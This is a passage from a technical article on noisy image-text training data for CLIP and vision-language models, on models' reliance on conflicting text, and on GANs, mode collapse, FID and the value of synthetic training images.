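Here $v_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $t_j$ is the embedding of caption $j$, and $\langle v_i,t_j\rangle$ is their similarity, which is at most 1. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much small differences in similarity matter. CLIP combines this loss with the same loss computed from captions to images.

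The loss trains the model to pick out each image's attached caption from all the captions in the batch. In a batch of four pairs with $\tau = 0.1$, if a bicycle photo has a similarity of 0.8 with its own caption and 0.2 with the other three, the model gives the right caption a probability of 99.3%, and the loss is 0.007. If the attached caption is instead a shipping notice with a similarity of 0.2, and another caption in the batch happens to describe a bicycle and has a similarity of 0.8, with the other two still at 0.2, the model gives the shipping notice a probability of 0.25%, and the loss is 6.0. Training then lowers the loss by pulling the photo towards the shipping notice and pushing it away from the caption that describes it.

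Scattered mismatches mostly cancel out, as random labels do. *PCSR* (2025) randomly mismatched 20% to 80% of the pairs in two collections of captioned photos. With 80% mismatched, a model trained with a method for handling mismatches still ranked a correct caption first for 63.1% of images in one test, compared with 58.7% for a rival method. Shuffled captions are the easiest case, though. On the web, the same shipping notice can appear beside thousands of photos of shoes, and a model can learn to associate the two.

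### Errors that captions and images share

The same person usually chooses both the image and its caption, so the two are not independent sources. If a seller describes a gold-plated ring as "solid gold", the photo won't reveal the error, because the two kinds of ring look the same. The loss rewards a model for matching the photo to the claim, whether or not the claim is true.

People also choose pictures to fit a text, so the pictures repeat whatever pattern the text has. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, measured such patterns in a public set of about 400 million image-text pairs from the web. Software located about 200 million people in the images, and classifiers labelled their perceived gender and race or ethnicity. About 42% of the people looked male and 35% female, and the rest were unclear or mixed. In images whose captions contained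 one of 63 crime-related words, the share of people who looked Middle Eastern was about three times as high as in the whole dataset. The share was 51% higher for people who looked Black and 22% lower for people who looked White. This skew would remain even if all of those captions were accurate.

Models trained on such data show similar patterns. For 2,261 words for social roles and occupations, Girrbach and colleagues calculated how often the matching images showed women. They compared this with how strongly CLIP associated each word with photos of women rather than men. A linear fit explained 57% to 71% of the variation between words, depending on the test photos. For Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on similar data, a linear fit explained about 64%.

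They didn't retrain a model on rebalanced data, so these correlations don't show how much rebalancing would help. Their results on race were inconclusive because too few captions matched people who didn't look White. The labels are also uncertain, since two human annotators agreed with each other on race or ethnicity only slightly more than they agreed with the classifier. *From Global to Local* (2025) reports that measurements of bias in CLIP depend on the data used for the measurement.

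Girrbach and colleagues cite earlier audits in which bias was stronger in models trained on a larger, related set of 2 billion pairs.

### Filtering pairs

Mismatches are easier to remove than shared errors because software can compare an image with its caption. The usual method is to use an existing CLIP model to score the similarity of each image and its caption, then discard pairs with low scores.

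*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark for comparing such filters, built on 12.8 billion image-text pairs from the web. Participants choose a subset of the pairs, train the same model on it with the same amount of computation, and test it on 38 tasks. One task is ImageNet, where the model sorts photos into 1,000 categories by finding the category name whose embedding is closest to the photo's. At the largest scale, the model trained with the best filter classified 79.2% of ImageNet photos correctly, 3.7 points more than OpenAI's CLIP model of the same design.

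The gains are larger when computation is scarce. On the medium-sized version, with 128 million pairs, the original baseline scored 17.6% on ImageNet without filtering. Filtering by CLIP scores and a check on the images gave 30.5% in a rerun for *Filter Like You Test* (2025). That paper's own method, which trains a scoring model to favor pairs that improve results on a target task, reached 40.1%. However, the target task was ImageNet itself, so this score probably overstates the gain on other tasks.

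Every model in this version trains on 128 million examples, so a smaller filtered set repeats until it reaches that number. Filtering therefore helps for the same reason it does with surplus web text. A strict filter also reduces variety. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) reports better results from a mixture that favors well-matched pairs but keeps many others.

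Adding a second source doesn't reliably help either. For *Quality Not Quantity* (2022), Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues trained CLIP models on six public sources of image-text pairs, separately and in combination. No source was best on every kind of unfamiliar test photo, and mixing sources gave results between those of the individual sources.

None of these filters would catch the gold-plated ring, because a CLIP model trained on web pairs gives a high score to any mistake that is common in them.

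### Rewriting captions

When an image has a bad caption, developers can keep the image and have a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, write a new caption. In *HQ-CLIP* (2025), the rewritten text was on average four times as long as the original. On several benchmarks, CLIP models trained on it beat others of the same design trained on a similar amount of data.

A captioning model can replace a shipping notice attached to a photo of a bicycle with a description of the bicycle. But it works only from the photo, so it may omit details the photographer gave, such as a species or street name. It also repeats its own mistakes, so recaptioning replaces people's scattered errors with consistent ones.

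Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, found repetitive captions in several public datasets. In two of them, nearly every caption opened with a stock phrase such as "The image shows". In a third, a set of anime pictures, 99% of captions began with one of 100 five-word openings. Such captions resemble each other more than the images do, which gives contrastive training less to learn from.

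They wrote their own captions in the style of requests to an image generator, starting with the main subject. To check accuracy, they extracted each claim from the first 64 words of a caption and had two other models judge it against the image. Across four comparisons, the new captions had 3.4 to 6.4 more supported claims each than the existing ones, and the share of unsupported claims was 5 to 16 percentage points lower. When they changed only the captioning model's instructions, the new style still added 3.0 to 3.6 supported claims. One of the two judges came from the same family as the captioning model, but the judge from another family gave similar results. They audited only the captions, so it is unknown how much the new style improves the accuracy of models trained on them.

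Rewriting captions can also have a drawback for models that learn language and vision together. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained such models from scratch on ordinary text plus captions from different sources. With rewritten captions, the models answered questions about images better but predicted ordinary text worse. The rewritten captions were also further from ordinary web text than the original web captions were (0.286 versus 0.196 on the paper's distance measure).

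### When one modality suppresses the other

A model may learn mostly from whichever modality is easier, even when the pairs are well matched. In *What Makes Training Multi-Modal Classification Networks Hard?* (2020), Wang, Tran and Feiszli attributed the often poor results of joint training partly to modalities overfitting at different speeds.

A simple network shows how this suppression can arise. Suppose it answers a yes/no question by adding a score from the sound, $s_a$, and a score from the video, $s_v$:

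$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_a+s_v)}}$$

If the right answer is yes, the loss is $-\ln p$, and its gradient with respect to each score is $p-1$. At the start $p$ is 0.5, so each encoder receives a gradient of size 0.5. Once the sound alone reaches a score of 3, $p$ is 0.953, and the gradient to the video encoder falls to 0.047. The video encoder then learns about a tenth as fast as at first, however useful the video is.

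*Modality Competition* (2022) proves a similar result for a class of neural networks. Joint training learns only some of the modalities, those whose features happen to correlate better with their encoder's random starting values, so it can sometimes favor an uninformative modality.

Most remedies change the loss or scale each modality's updates so that the slower one catches up. In its 2025 paper, one such method, *AIM*, raised accuracy over plain joint training by 13.9 points on clips of actors expressing emotions, and by 7.4 and 10.1 points on two video datasets. The best earlier rebalancing method was only 1.6 points behind on the emotion clips, so most of the gain came from rebalancing itself rather than from any particular technique.

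Rebalancing also makes a model less dependent on one input. In *See-Saw Modality Balance* (2025), a standard model that classified food from photos and text scored 76.0% with both, 63.5% without the text and only 13.0% without the photo. After rebalancing, it scored 80.3%, 65.0% and 25.5%, so it still did very poorly without the photo. On a set of films, the score with both inputs fell slightly, from 44.1 to 43.2, so forcing a model to use both doesn't always help. *BalanceBenchmark* (2025) notes that researchers have tested most of these methods on only a few datasets.

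Giving each modality some layers of its own can reduce competition between modalities in large models. When Tong and colleagues replaced shared layers with separate ones for text and images, text perplexity fell from 15.93 to 15.13, and a score for generated images rose from 0.45 to 0.47. Computation per token stayed the same.

### When the text contradicts the image

Developers build many vision-language models by attaching a vision encoder to a language model already trained on a huge amount of text. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) discusses the vision encoder's small size relative to the language model as one explanation for why these models rely so heavily on text.

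Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, measured this reliance in ten models. They added a short text to questions about images, and GPT-4o wrote the false texts to support a wrong answer. A note before each text warned that it might contain errors. The table shows results for everyday photos. The last column covers questions where a model gave different answers from the image alone and from the text alone. Of the final answers that matched either one, it gives the share that matched the text.

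| Model | Accuracy, no text | Accuracy, false text | Followed the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 | 68.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 70.8 | 27.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 | 50.8 | 29.2 |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1 | 25.5 | 82.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0 | 42.9 | 67.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5 | 28.7 | 85.5 |

The models that scored best without text were open models, and they lost 35 to 40 points when given false text, so accuracy on clean inputs was a poor predictor of robustness. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text lowered its reliance on text only from 16.8% to 14.2%. Fine-tuning on examples with varied texts worked better. Deng and colleagues suggest that too much text-only training causes the reliance on text, and they support this with a theoretical argument.

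Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, give a different explanation. They measured how strongly four open models favored one answer over another when given the question alone, with the text, with the image, and with both. A simple sum predicted the result with both inputs:

$$s = \beta_T\,e_T + \beta_V\,e_V + \pi_0$$

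Here $e_T$ and $e_V$ are the evidence from the text and the image, $\pi_0$ is the preference from the question alone, and $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ are weights that stay fixed for each model and dataset. A positive $s$ favors the text's answer. The weights were fitted on inputs with at most one damaged modality, then used to predict cases in which both were damaged. The sum explained 80% to 86% of the variation in three models and 69% in the fourth.

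On undamaged inputs, the evidence from the text was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as that from the image, because the text stated the answer outright. Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V could therefore still follow the text, even though they gave it only 0.56 to 0.68 times the weight they gave the image. For example, with text evidence of 4, image evidence of −2, weights of 0.6 for the text and 1 for the image, and no prior preference, $s$ is 0.4 and the text's answer gets 60% of the probability. Evidence also gets weaker as an input gets noisier, so these models respond to reliability, much as the gated fusion methods do.

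The sum treats the text and the image as independent evidence, and letting the two interact barely improved its predictions. If a web page's caption and photo share a mistake, the sum counts that mistake twice.

Newer models also struggle with false text inside an image. For *SIGNPOST-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models estimate where a photo was taken. The researchers edited street signs and shop names in 5,111 scenes to remove the text or replace it with the name of a place on another continent. The location score in the table is 100 for an exact answer and halves with every 139 km of error.

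| Model | Original photo | Text removed | False place name | Answers within 50 km of the false place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.9 | 49.2 | 43.8 | 6.7% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 45.7 | 37.0 | 11.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1 | 40.9 | 34.5 | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 42.8 | 34.5 | 25.5 | 16.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 38.9 | 34.2 | 29.0 | 9.6% |
| Grok 4 | 38.2 | 27.1 | 17.9 | 19.9% |

Across all 20 models, the median error rose from 282 km with the original signs to 1,347 km with the false ones. The larger Qwen model did better on the original photos and worse on the false signs. Every model in the table would be somewhat less accurate if it ignored text completely, because correct text helps. Unrelated foreign words also increased the error, by 959 km on average compared with no text, so some of the added error comes from confusion rather than from following the false sign.

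Models often fail to use contradictions they can detect. *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026) tested eight fast decision models with false descriptions of images. The models rejected 86.5% of the false claims when asked about each one directly, but got 26.4% of tasks wrong when the false claims appeared in the prompt. Instructing the models to examine the image first cut the error rate to 20.0%. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) found that the order of the inputs also matters when text conflicts with images or speech.

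Vision-language models can favor language over an image even when they are given no false text. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) tested eleven open models on images that contradicted what is normally true. The models often gave the usual answer instead of the one in the image, and did so more often when the image was blurred. A vision-language model may therefore repeat a falsehood from its training text even when a photo contradicts it.

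Information can be harder for models to read from an image than from text, even when the two don't conflict. *ChemArgus* (2026) gave seven leading models the same chemistry problems with either figures or written descriptions of the figures. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K3 scored 6.5 to 7.7 points lower with the figures, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.6 and MiniMax M3 scored 0.4 to 2.0 points higher with them.

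### Multimodal models and their text-only counterparts

If images repaired flawed text, a model trained on both should do better on text-only tests than one trained on the same text alone. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, ran this comparison with 250 billion tokens of ordinary text, adding up to 75 billion tokens of image-text data. These are the accuracies of their largest models, with 3 billion active parameters:

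| Text-only test | Text alone | Text plus 75 billion image-text tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Broad academic knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 57.8 | 58.0 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 56.1 | 57.9 |
| Factual questions (NaturalQuestions) | 22.7 | 23.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 48.8 | 52.4 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 45.0 | 40.8 |
| Spatial reasoning (SpatialEval) | 36.0 | 41.4 |
| Average of 16 tests | 44.8 | 46.0 |

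The average rose by 1.3 points, and scores on factual knowledge hardly changed. The 5.5-point gain in spatial reasoning is less certain than it looks, because the text-only model had scored 40.3 on the same test shortly before the end of training. But on two text-only tasks about mazes and maps, the multimodal models consistently did better, and their lead grew with model size. The multimodal models also trained on 30% more tokens. Wu and colleagues estimate that matching the text-only model's loss on text with this mixture would take 16.9% more total computation, so the images make learning from text somewhat less efficient.

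Tong and colleagues found that adding silent video to 520 billion tokens of text slightly improved the prediction of web text, whereas adding image-caption pairs made it worse. On text from a different source, every mixture did slightly worse than text alone. They suspect that the captions caused the harm, since captions are also text and differ from ordinary writing.

*Seeing to Generalize* (2026) provides the best evidence that images can correct something learned from text. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.0% on a text-only retrieval task, compared with 62.6% for the language model it was built on. In a controlled version, a model trained only on text found objects almost entirely by their position in a list, a shortcut that failed on unfamiliar inputs. Training on images and then on a mixture of images and text raised accuracy on those inputs from 37.2% to 69.5%, because the model learned a more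 reliable method. The shortcut resembles the problem of misleading cues, and the result doesn't show that images correct false statements.

Other comparisons suggest that visual training changes how a model uses what it has learned. Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, found that vision-language models often beat their text-only counterparts on questions about categories, such as whether a dog is an animal, even though both had nearly the same underlying knowledge of the categories. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that removing an internal direction linked to visual training worsened performance on spatial tasks in text but not on logic tasks. However, *A failure of Imagination* (2026) found that the standard training of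 Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral did not meaningfully improve performance on text tasks that are easier to solve with a picture.

Visual training can also weaken a model's language skills. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) found that it lowered text-only performance in Basque, a language with little training data. Adding Basque text until it made up 17% of the training data recovered only part of the loss, so the images did not compensate for the shortage of text.

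There is less evidence for sound. *Multimodal View Training* (2026) taught facts to four text-only language models using text together with image and speech versions of the same text. Recall in question answering rose by an average of 17.8 points compared with text alone. But the images and speech repeated the text, so the method would presumably also help a model remember false statements. In *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026), training on text alone improved reasoning about sound and video but weakened perception.

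These comparisons show that images can add spatial skills and correct some shortcuts, but that using them takes more computation. They used ordinary text or chosen facts rather than text with a known noise fraction, so they don't show whether images or sound can make up for false or garbled text in a large model. A direct test, like those for fused sensors, would use deliberately corrupted text. The benefit would probably be largest for facts a camera can record, such as the color of a ripe lemon, and smallest for facts such as the year a bridge opened.

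## How GANs make training data and what limits its value

If a dataset has too few photos of rural kitchens, a second sensor doesn't help much. Taking more photos can be slow and expensive, so researchers try to generate images instead, for instance with a GAN, which can produce thousands in a few minutes. Their value as training data depends on how closely they match real photos and how much they add to the images the GAN learned from.

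### The generator and the discriminator

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a sample, such as an image. The discriminator $D$ takes an image $x$ and outputs the probability $D(x)$ that it came from the real dataset rather than from the generator. Both networks train on the same quantity:

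$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\ln D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\ln(1-D(G(z)))]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, over real images in the first term and over random inputs in the second. Training the discriminator raises the sum by pushing $D$ towards 1 for real images and towards 0 for generated ones, while training the generator lowers it. The sum is −0.21 if the discriminator outputs 0.9 for real images and 0.1 for generated ones, and −1.39 if it can't tell them apart and outputs 0.5 for everything.

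One training step goes as follows:

1. Generate a batch of images from random inputs, and draw the same number of real images.
2. Run the discriminator on both batches, and change its parameters slightly to raise the sum.
3. Generate a new batch and run the discriminator on it, this time leaving its parameters fixed.
4. Calculate how the pixels would have to change to raise the discriminator's outputs, trace this back through the generator, and change the generator's parameters accordingly.

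The generator never receives a real image, so everything it learns about the data comes through the discriminator. Step 4 also needs outputs that can change by tiny amounts, such as pixel values. Words can't change this way, which is one reason researchers have used GANs much more for images than for text.

Early in training, the formula gives the generator very little to learn from. If the discriminator outputs 0.01 for a generated image, the gradient of $\ln(1-D)$ with respect to the discriminator's raw score has a size of only 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggest training the generator to maximize $\ln D(G(z))$ instead, which has a gradient of 0.99 in the same case and leads to the same end point.

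For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_G(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_G$ are the probabilities of $x$ among real and generated images. If rural kitchens make up 20% of the real photos and 5% of the generated ones, the output for a typical rural kitchen is 0.8, and the generator can improve by making more of them. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the only optimum is a generator that matches the data exactly, where $D^*$ is 0.5 everywhere. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its best after every step.

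This optimum also reproduces the flaws in the data. To make labelled examples, developers use a conditional GAN, whose generator also receives a category name. If 5% of the photos labelled "husky" show wolves, 5% of the "husky" images from a perfect conditional GAN will show wolves too. Each new batch therefore has the same noise fraction η and repeats any systematic error.

### Mode collapse

In practice, generators often reproduce only part of the variety in the data, which is called mode collapse. A mode is a cluster of similar samples, such as the beagle photos in a collection of dog pictures. If the discriminator gives beagles its highest outputs, the generator can lower its loss by making only beagles. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that this can happen when the generator trains for too long without updates to the discriminator.

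In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) trace the limited variety of GAN images to the original training objective, which only requires the discriminator to separate real images as a whole from generated ones. When a single boundary does this, the generator can move all its images just across that boundary and ignore most kinds of real image. They instead use an older loss, the relativistic loss, which scores each generated image relative to a real one. This keeps a boundary near every real image, so a generator that skips one kind can't reach the lowest loss.

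One test compared both losses on images that each combine three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 equally common combinations. With the same small networks, the GAN trained with the original loss produced 693 of the combinations, and the one trained with the relativistic loss produced all 1,000. Both runs needed a penalty that keeps the discriminator's gradients small on real and generated images. When the penalty covered only real images, training diverged with either loss.

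Counting modes can miss a partial collapse. In *CADMA* (2026), researchers gradually moved generated samples from six of seven clusters into the seventh. Every cluster kept some samples until the last stage, so the count would have stayed at seven until then, even as six clusters emptied. *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) points out that a generator can also reach every mode but produce little variety within each. For example, it might draw each breed of dog in only one pose.

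Mode collapse is especially harmful when generated data is meant to correct sampling bias, because generators easily drop the rare cases that the dataset needs most. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (Kua and Song, 2026) cites a study that attributed the low value of generated training images to the generators leaving out rare modes.

### Training a GAN on few images

A high-quality GAN normally needs about 100,000 to 1 million training images. In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2020), Karras, Aittala and colleagues trained NVIDIA's StyleGAN2 on subsets of a collection of 70,000 face photos. All the runs began the same way, but at some point the generated images started getting worse, and this happened earlier with fewer photos.

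The cause was that the discriminator had memorized its training photos. Its outputs for these photos and for generated images drifted apart, while its outputs for real photos outside the training set moved toward those for generated images. A discriminator that recognizes 2,000 particular photos doesn't need to learn what faces look like in general, so its gradients no longer carry information about which kinds of face the generator is missing. Karras and colleagues found that the gradients came to depend on a few features. Without a countermeasure, training on fewer than 30,000 photos generally produced images of poor quality and little variety.

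Adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA) randomly flips, rotates, shifts or recolors both real and generated images before they reach the discriminator, which makes the training images much harder to memorize. The generator still learns to make upright faces as long as some images stay unrotated, because upright faces are then the most common and the generator can match that mixture only by making upright faces itself. In the ADA paper's tests, this held if each change was applied less than about 80% of the time. ADA adjusts the strength of the augmentation during training so that the discriminator gives about 80% of the training images a positive score. That share would approach 100% if the discriminator memorized them all.

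With ADA, a few thousand images often gave results that had previously needed ten times as many. But with only 2,000 face photos, ADA augmented the images beyond the safe limit, and quality eventually declined. Karras and colleagues stress that augmentation doesn't replace real data.

### What FID measures and misses

Researchers usually score generated images by their Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. Inception-v3, a network trained to classify the photos in ImageNet, turns each image into a list of features. FID compares the features' averages $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$, which describe how the features vary together, between the real images ($r$) and the generated ones ($g$). *MIND* (2026) gives the formula:

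$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \text{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

For a single feature with standard deviations $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_g$, the FID is $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$. A lower score is better. On 1,336 portraits from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, StyleGAN2 had an FID of 57.3 without ADA and 18.2 with it.

FID compares only the averages and covariances of image features. Suppose a feature follows a bell curve in real images, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If half of a generator's images have a value of exactly −1 and the other half exactly +1, the mean and standard deviation are the same, so FID on that feature is zero even though almost all the variety is lost.

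The score also depends on the number of images. *MIND* reports that researchers usually generate 10,000 or 50,000 for a reliable estimate. Karras and colleagues calculated the FID of a hypothetical generator that only copies its training photos, and found that with 2,000 photos or fewer, the error from the small sample dominated the score. With 1,000 photos, ADA's FID was as good as that of the copies, so FID could no longer distinguish a real generator from one that only copies.

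FID can also mislead because its features come from a network trained on ImageNet. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites evidence that FID rates the quality of some generated faces lower than people do. Some GANs use a network pretrained on ImageNet inside their discriminator. According to Huang and colleagues, this improves FID without making the images look better to people.

Precision and recall measure quality and coverage separately. Precision is the share of generated images that lie close to real ones in the feature space, and recall is the share of real images that lie close to generated ones. "Close" means within the distance from an image to its third-nearest neighbor in its own set. In *One Pass Is Not Enough*, Esmaeilzadeh, Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues (2026) compared models on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photos in ten categories:

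| Model | Precision | Recall | FID | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL (GAN) | 0.674 | 0.467 | 1.86 | 3.6 |
| EDM (diffusion model) | 0.675 | 0.618 | 1.96 | 14.6 |
| Mean Flows (one step) | 0.687 | 0.586 | 2.87 | 1.3 |
| Their own method | 0.896 | 0.773 | 3.97 | 6.7 |

StyleGAN-XL has the best FID of the four methods but covers less than half of the real images. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues' method, which trains the generator to produce something close to every training photo, has the worst FID and the best coverage. For training data, coverage probably matters more than a small improvement in FID. But Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues measured coverage (recall) against the training photos, so a generator could score well by copying them.

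### What a generator can add

A generator trained only on one dataset can't add information about the world that the dataset lacks, because its only other input is random numbers. If a collection has twelve photos of rural kitchens, a GAN can produce ten thousand more, but it has no way to learn what a thirteenth real kitchen looks like. Generated data may still be useful, since cleaning a dataset also helps without adding information. But any gain has to come from something other than new information, and there are three main candidates.

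The first is smoothing. A generator's design favors certain kinds of variation, such as gradual changes between two similar kitchens. If these in-between images are realistic, a classifier trained on them is less likely to memorize the original twelve. Kua and Song describe the generator's design as the researcher's chosen assumption about images, and note that their experiments can't separate the value of this assumption from the value of restating the training data. Flipping and cropping real photos has a similar smoothing effect and needs no generator.

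Generated images can also balance the classes, which works like giving more weight to examples from the smaller classes, but with variations instead of exact repeats. This changes the class proportions in the training data, which can be a drawback. In DermaMNIST, a set of skin images that Kua and Song used, 67% of the images belong to a single one of the seven classes. Adding one class-balanced generated image per real image ($m$ = 1) lowers that share to 41%, while the share in the test set stays at 67%. Balancing helps if the aim is equal accuracy on every class, but not necessarily if it is average accuracy on typical patients.

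The remaining source is outside data. A generator pretrained on millions of other images can supply kitchens that the small dataset lacks. On the museum portraits, Karras and colleagues used ADA both when training from scratch and when starting from a GAN pretrained on face photos. Pretraining lowered the error from 2.41 to 0.81 on KID, a score similar to FID but more reliable for small sets. The variety of the outside images seemed to matter more than their similarity to the target. But outside images can also be used directly as training data. Kua and Song cite studies in which real images retrieved from a generator's pretraining data worked as well as or better than its synthetic images.

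### The excess-risk bound

Generated images therefore have a drawback, because they differ from real ones, and a possible benefit, because they enlarge the training set. Kua and Song combine both in one upper bound on the excess risk, which is how much a classifier's error rate on new real images exceeds the lowest rate that any classifier of its type could reach.

They extend a theorem that Zheng, Wu and Li (2023) proved in *Toward Understanding Generative Data Augmentation*. The older theorem puts an upper limit on the gap between a classifier's training error and its error on new data, but a smaller gap doesn't always mean a better classifier. In one simulation by Zheng and colleagues, the classifier averaged ten training points with 100 coordinates each, and adding generated points shrank the gap considerably. Because the generated points scatter around the averages of the real ones,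 they can hardly have improved the classifier and must have narrowed the gap mainly by raising the training error. Excess risk avoids this problem because it depends only on errors on real data.

With $m$ generated images per real image, the training data comes from the mixture

$$P_m = \frac{1}{1+m}\,P + \frac{m}{1+m}\,P_{\text{gen}},$$

where $P$ is the distribution of real images and $P_{\text{gen}}$ that of generated ones. This is Huber's contamination model with η = $m/(1+m)$. The bound uses the total variation distance $d_{\text{TV}}$ between $P$ and $P_{\text{gen}}$, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If 30% of real kitchens have a gas stove and 20% of generated ones do, $d_{\text{TV}}$ is at least 0.1.

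For $n$ real images, the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ and, up to constant factors, has the form

$$\text{excess risk} \;\lesssim\; \frac{2m}{1+m}\,d_{\text{TV}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{(1+m)\,n}} + \text{stability} + \text{dependence} + \text{training error}.$$

The first term is the error that synthetic data can add. A share $m/(1+m)$ of the mixture is generated, so a classifier's error rate on the mixture can differ from its rate on real images by at most $\frac{m}{1+m}d_{\text{TV}}$. The factor of 2 arises because training compares classifiers, and the error rates of two classifiers can shift in opposite directions. With $m$ = 1 and $d_{\text{TV}}$ = 0.1, each rate can shift by up to 5 points. A classifier with a true error rate of 5% and one with 15% could both have 10% on the mixture, and training might pick the worse one.

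The second term is the benefit, since it shrinks as the training set grows from $n$ to $(1+m)n$ images. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) and with 10,000 real images, it is 0.0173 without generated data and 0.0122 with $m$ = 1, so it falls by about 0.005. At $m$ = 1, the cost is exactly $d_{\text{TV}}$. Looking only at these two terms, generated data lowers the bound only if $d_{\text{TV}}$ is smaller than that fall:

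| Real images | Second term, no generated data | Second term, $m$ = 1 | Largest $d_{\text{TV}}$ that pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.173 | 0.122 | 0.051 |
| 1,000 | 0.055 | 0.039 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 0.0173 | 0.0122 | 0.0051 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0017 | 0.0012 | 0.0005 |

A generator trained on 100 images can be ten times as far from reality as one trained on 10,000 and still be useful, but it is also likely to be further away because it has learned from fewer images.

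Kua and Song's measurements suggest that this second effect can be the stronger one. They can't calculate $d_{\text{TV}}$ for images, but a classifier's error rates on real and generated images can differ by at most $d_{\text{TV}}$. The largest difference they found among 36 classifiers is therefore a lower bound on it. On CIFAR-10, using a fifth of the real images raised this bound from 0.10 to 0.28 for one diffusion model and from 0.03 to 0.13 for another. These are increases by factors of 2.8 and 4.3, while the allowed distance grows only by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, or 2.2. The generators also trained for fewer steps on the smaller sets, which probably explains part of the rise.

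### Terms left out of the example

The example leaves out three parts of the bound. The stability terms depend on how much the classifier changes when one training example changes, which is hard to estimate for a neural network. The training error is zero only if the classifier labels every training image correctly.

The dependence term measures how much the generated images would change if one real image were different. It is zero without generated data and large for a generator that memorizes. If a generator only copied its training images at random and $m$ = 1, any given real image would have a 63% chance of appearing among the copies, and the dependence term alone would exceed 1, the highest possible error rate. The distance $d_{\text{TV}}$ would also be close to 1, because new real images almost never match the copies exactly. The bound penalizes such a generator as heavily as possible,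 although its FID would be excellent.

The formula also omits constant factors, and it compares upper limits on the two classifiers' errors, so it can't show which error is lower. On CIFAR-10, with 45,000 training images, the formula gives a benefit at $m$ = 1 only when $d_{\text{TV}}$ is at most about 0.0024. All of Kua and Song's generators had distances of at least 0.03, yet some raised accuracy. A generated image can differ from every real one in ways that don't matter for classifying it, such as a slight change of color, and $d_{\text{TV}}$ counts these differences fully. *On the Reliability of Generative Augmentation* (2026) derives a similar bound with the Wasserstein distance, which gives small differences little weight. The penalty in that bound also grows in proportion to the generated share of the data.

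The bound is therefore useful for predicting the direction of an effect but not its size. Generated data should help less when the generator's distribution is further from the real one or when real data is plentiful. The gain also can't exceed the excess risk of the classifier trained on real data alone, so a classifier that is already close to the best of its type has little to gain.

Zheng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for GANs. With $n$ real images, their error bound for real data alone shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, while the bound for real data plus about as many GAN images shrinks no faster than $(\ln n/n)^{1/4}$. Going from 100 to 10,000 real images lowers the first bound by a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of at most 2.7. They infer that GAN data can't help much, and may do harm, when real data is plentiful, but that it can be valuable when real data is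 so scarce that the classifier memorizes it.

### GANs and diffusion models

None of Kua and Song's generators was a GAN, which reflects how much image generation has changed since 2014. *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) states that GANs are typically no longer the first choice for generative tasks, partly because of mode collapse. Diffusion models have largely replaced them. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise over many steps.

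Diffusion models usually cover the data better than GANs, as the recall scores for EDM and StyleGAN-XL show, though they also tend to miss rare cases. Huang and colleagues' modern GAN narrowed the gap. Its recall on CIFAR-10 peaked at 0.57, compared with 0.47 for StyleGAN-XL. On small ImageNet images it reached 0.59, compared with about 0.63 for many diffusion models. Huang and colleagues haven't tested it on large images or text-to-image generation.

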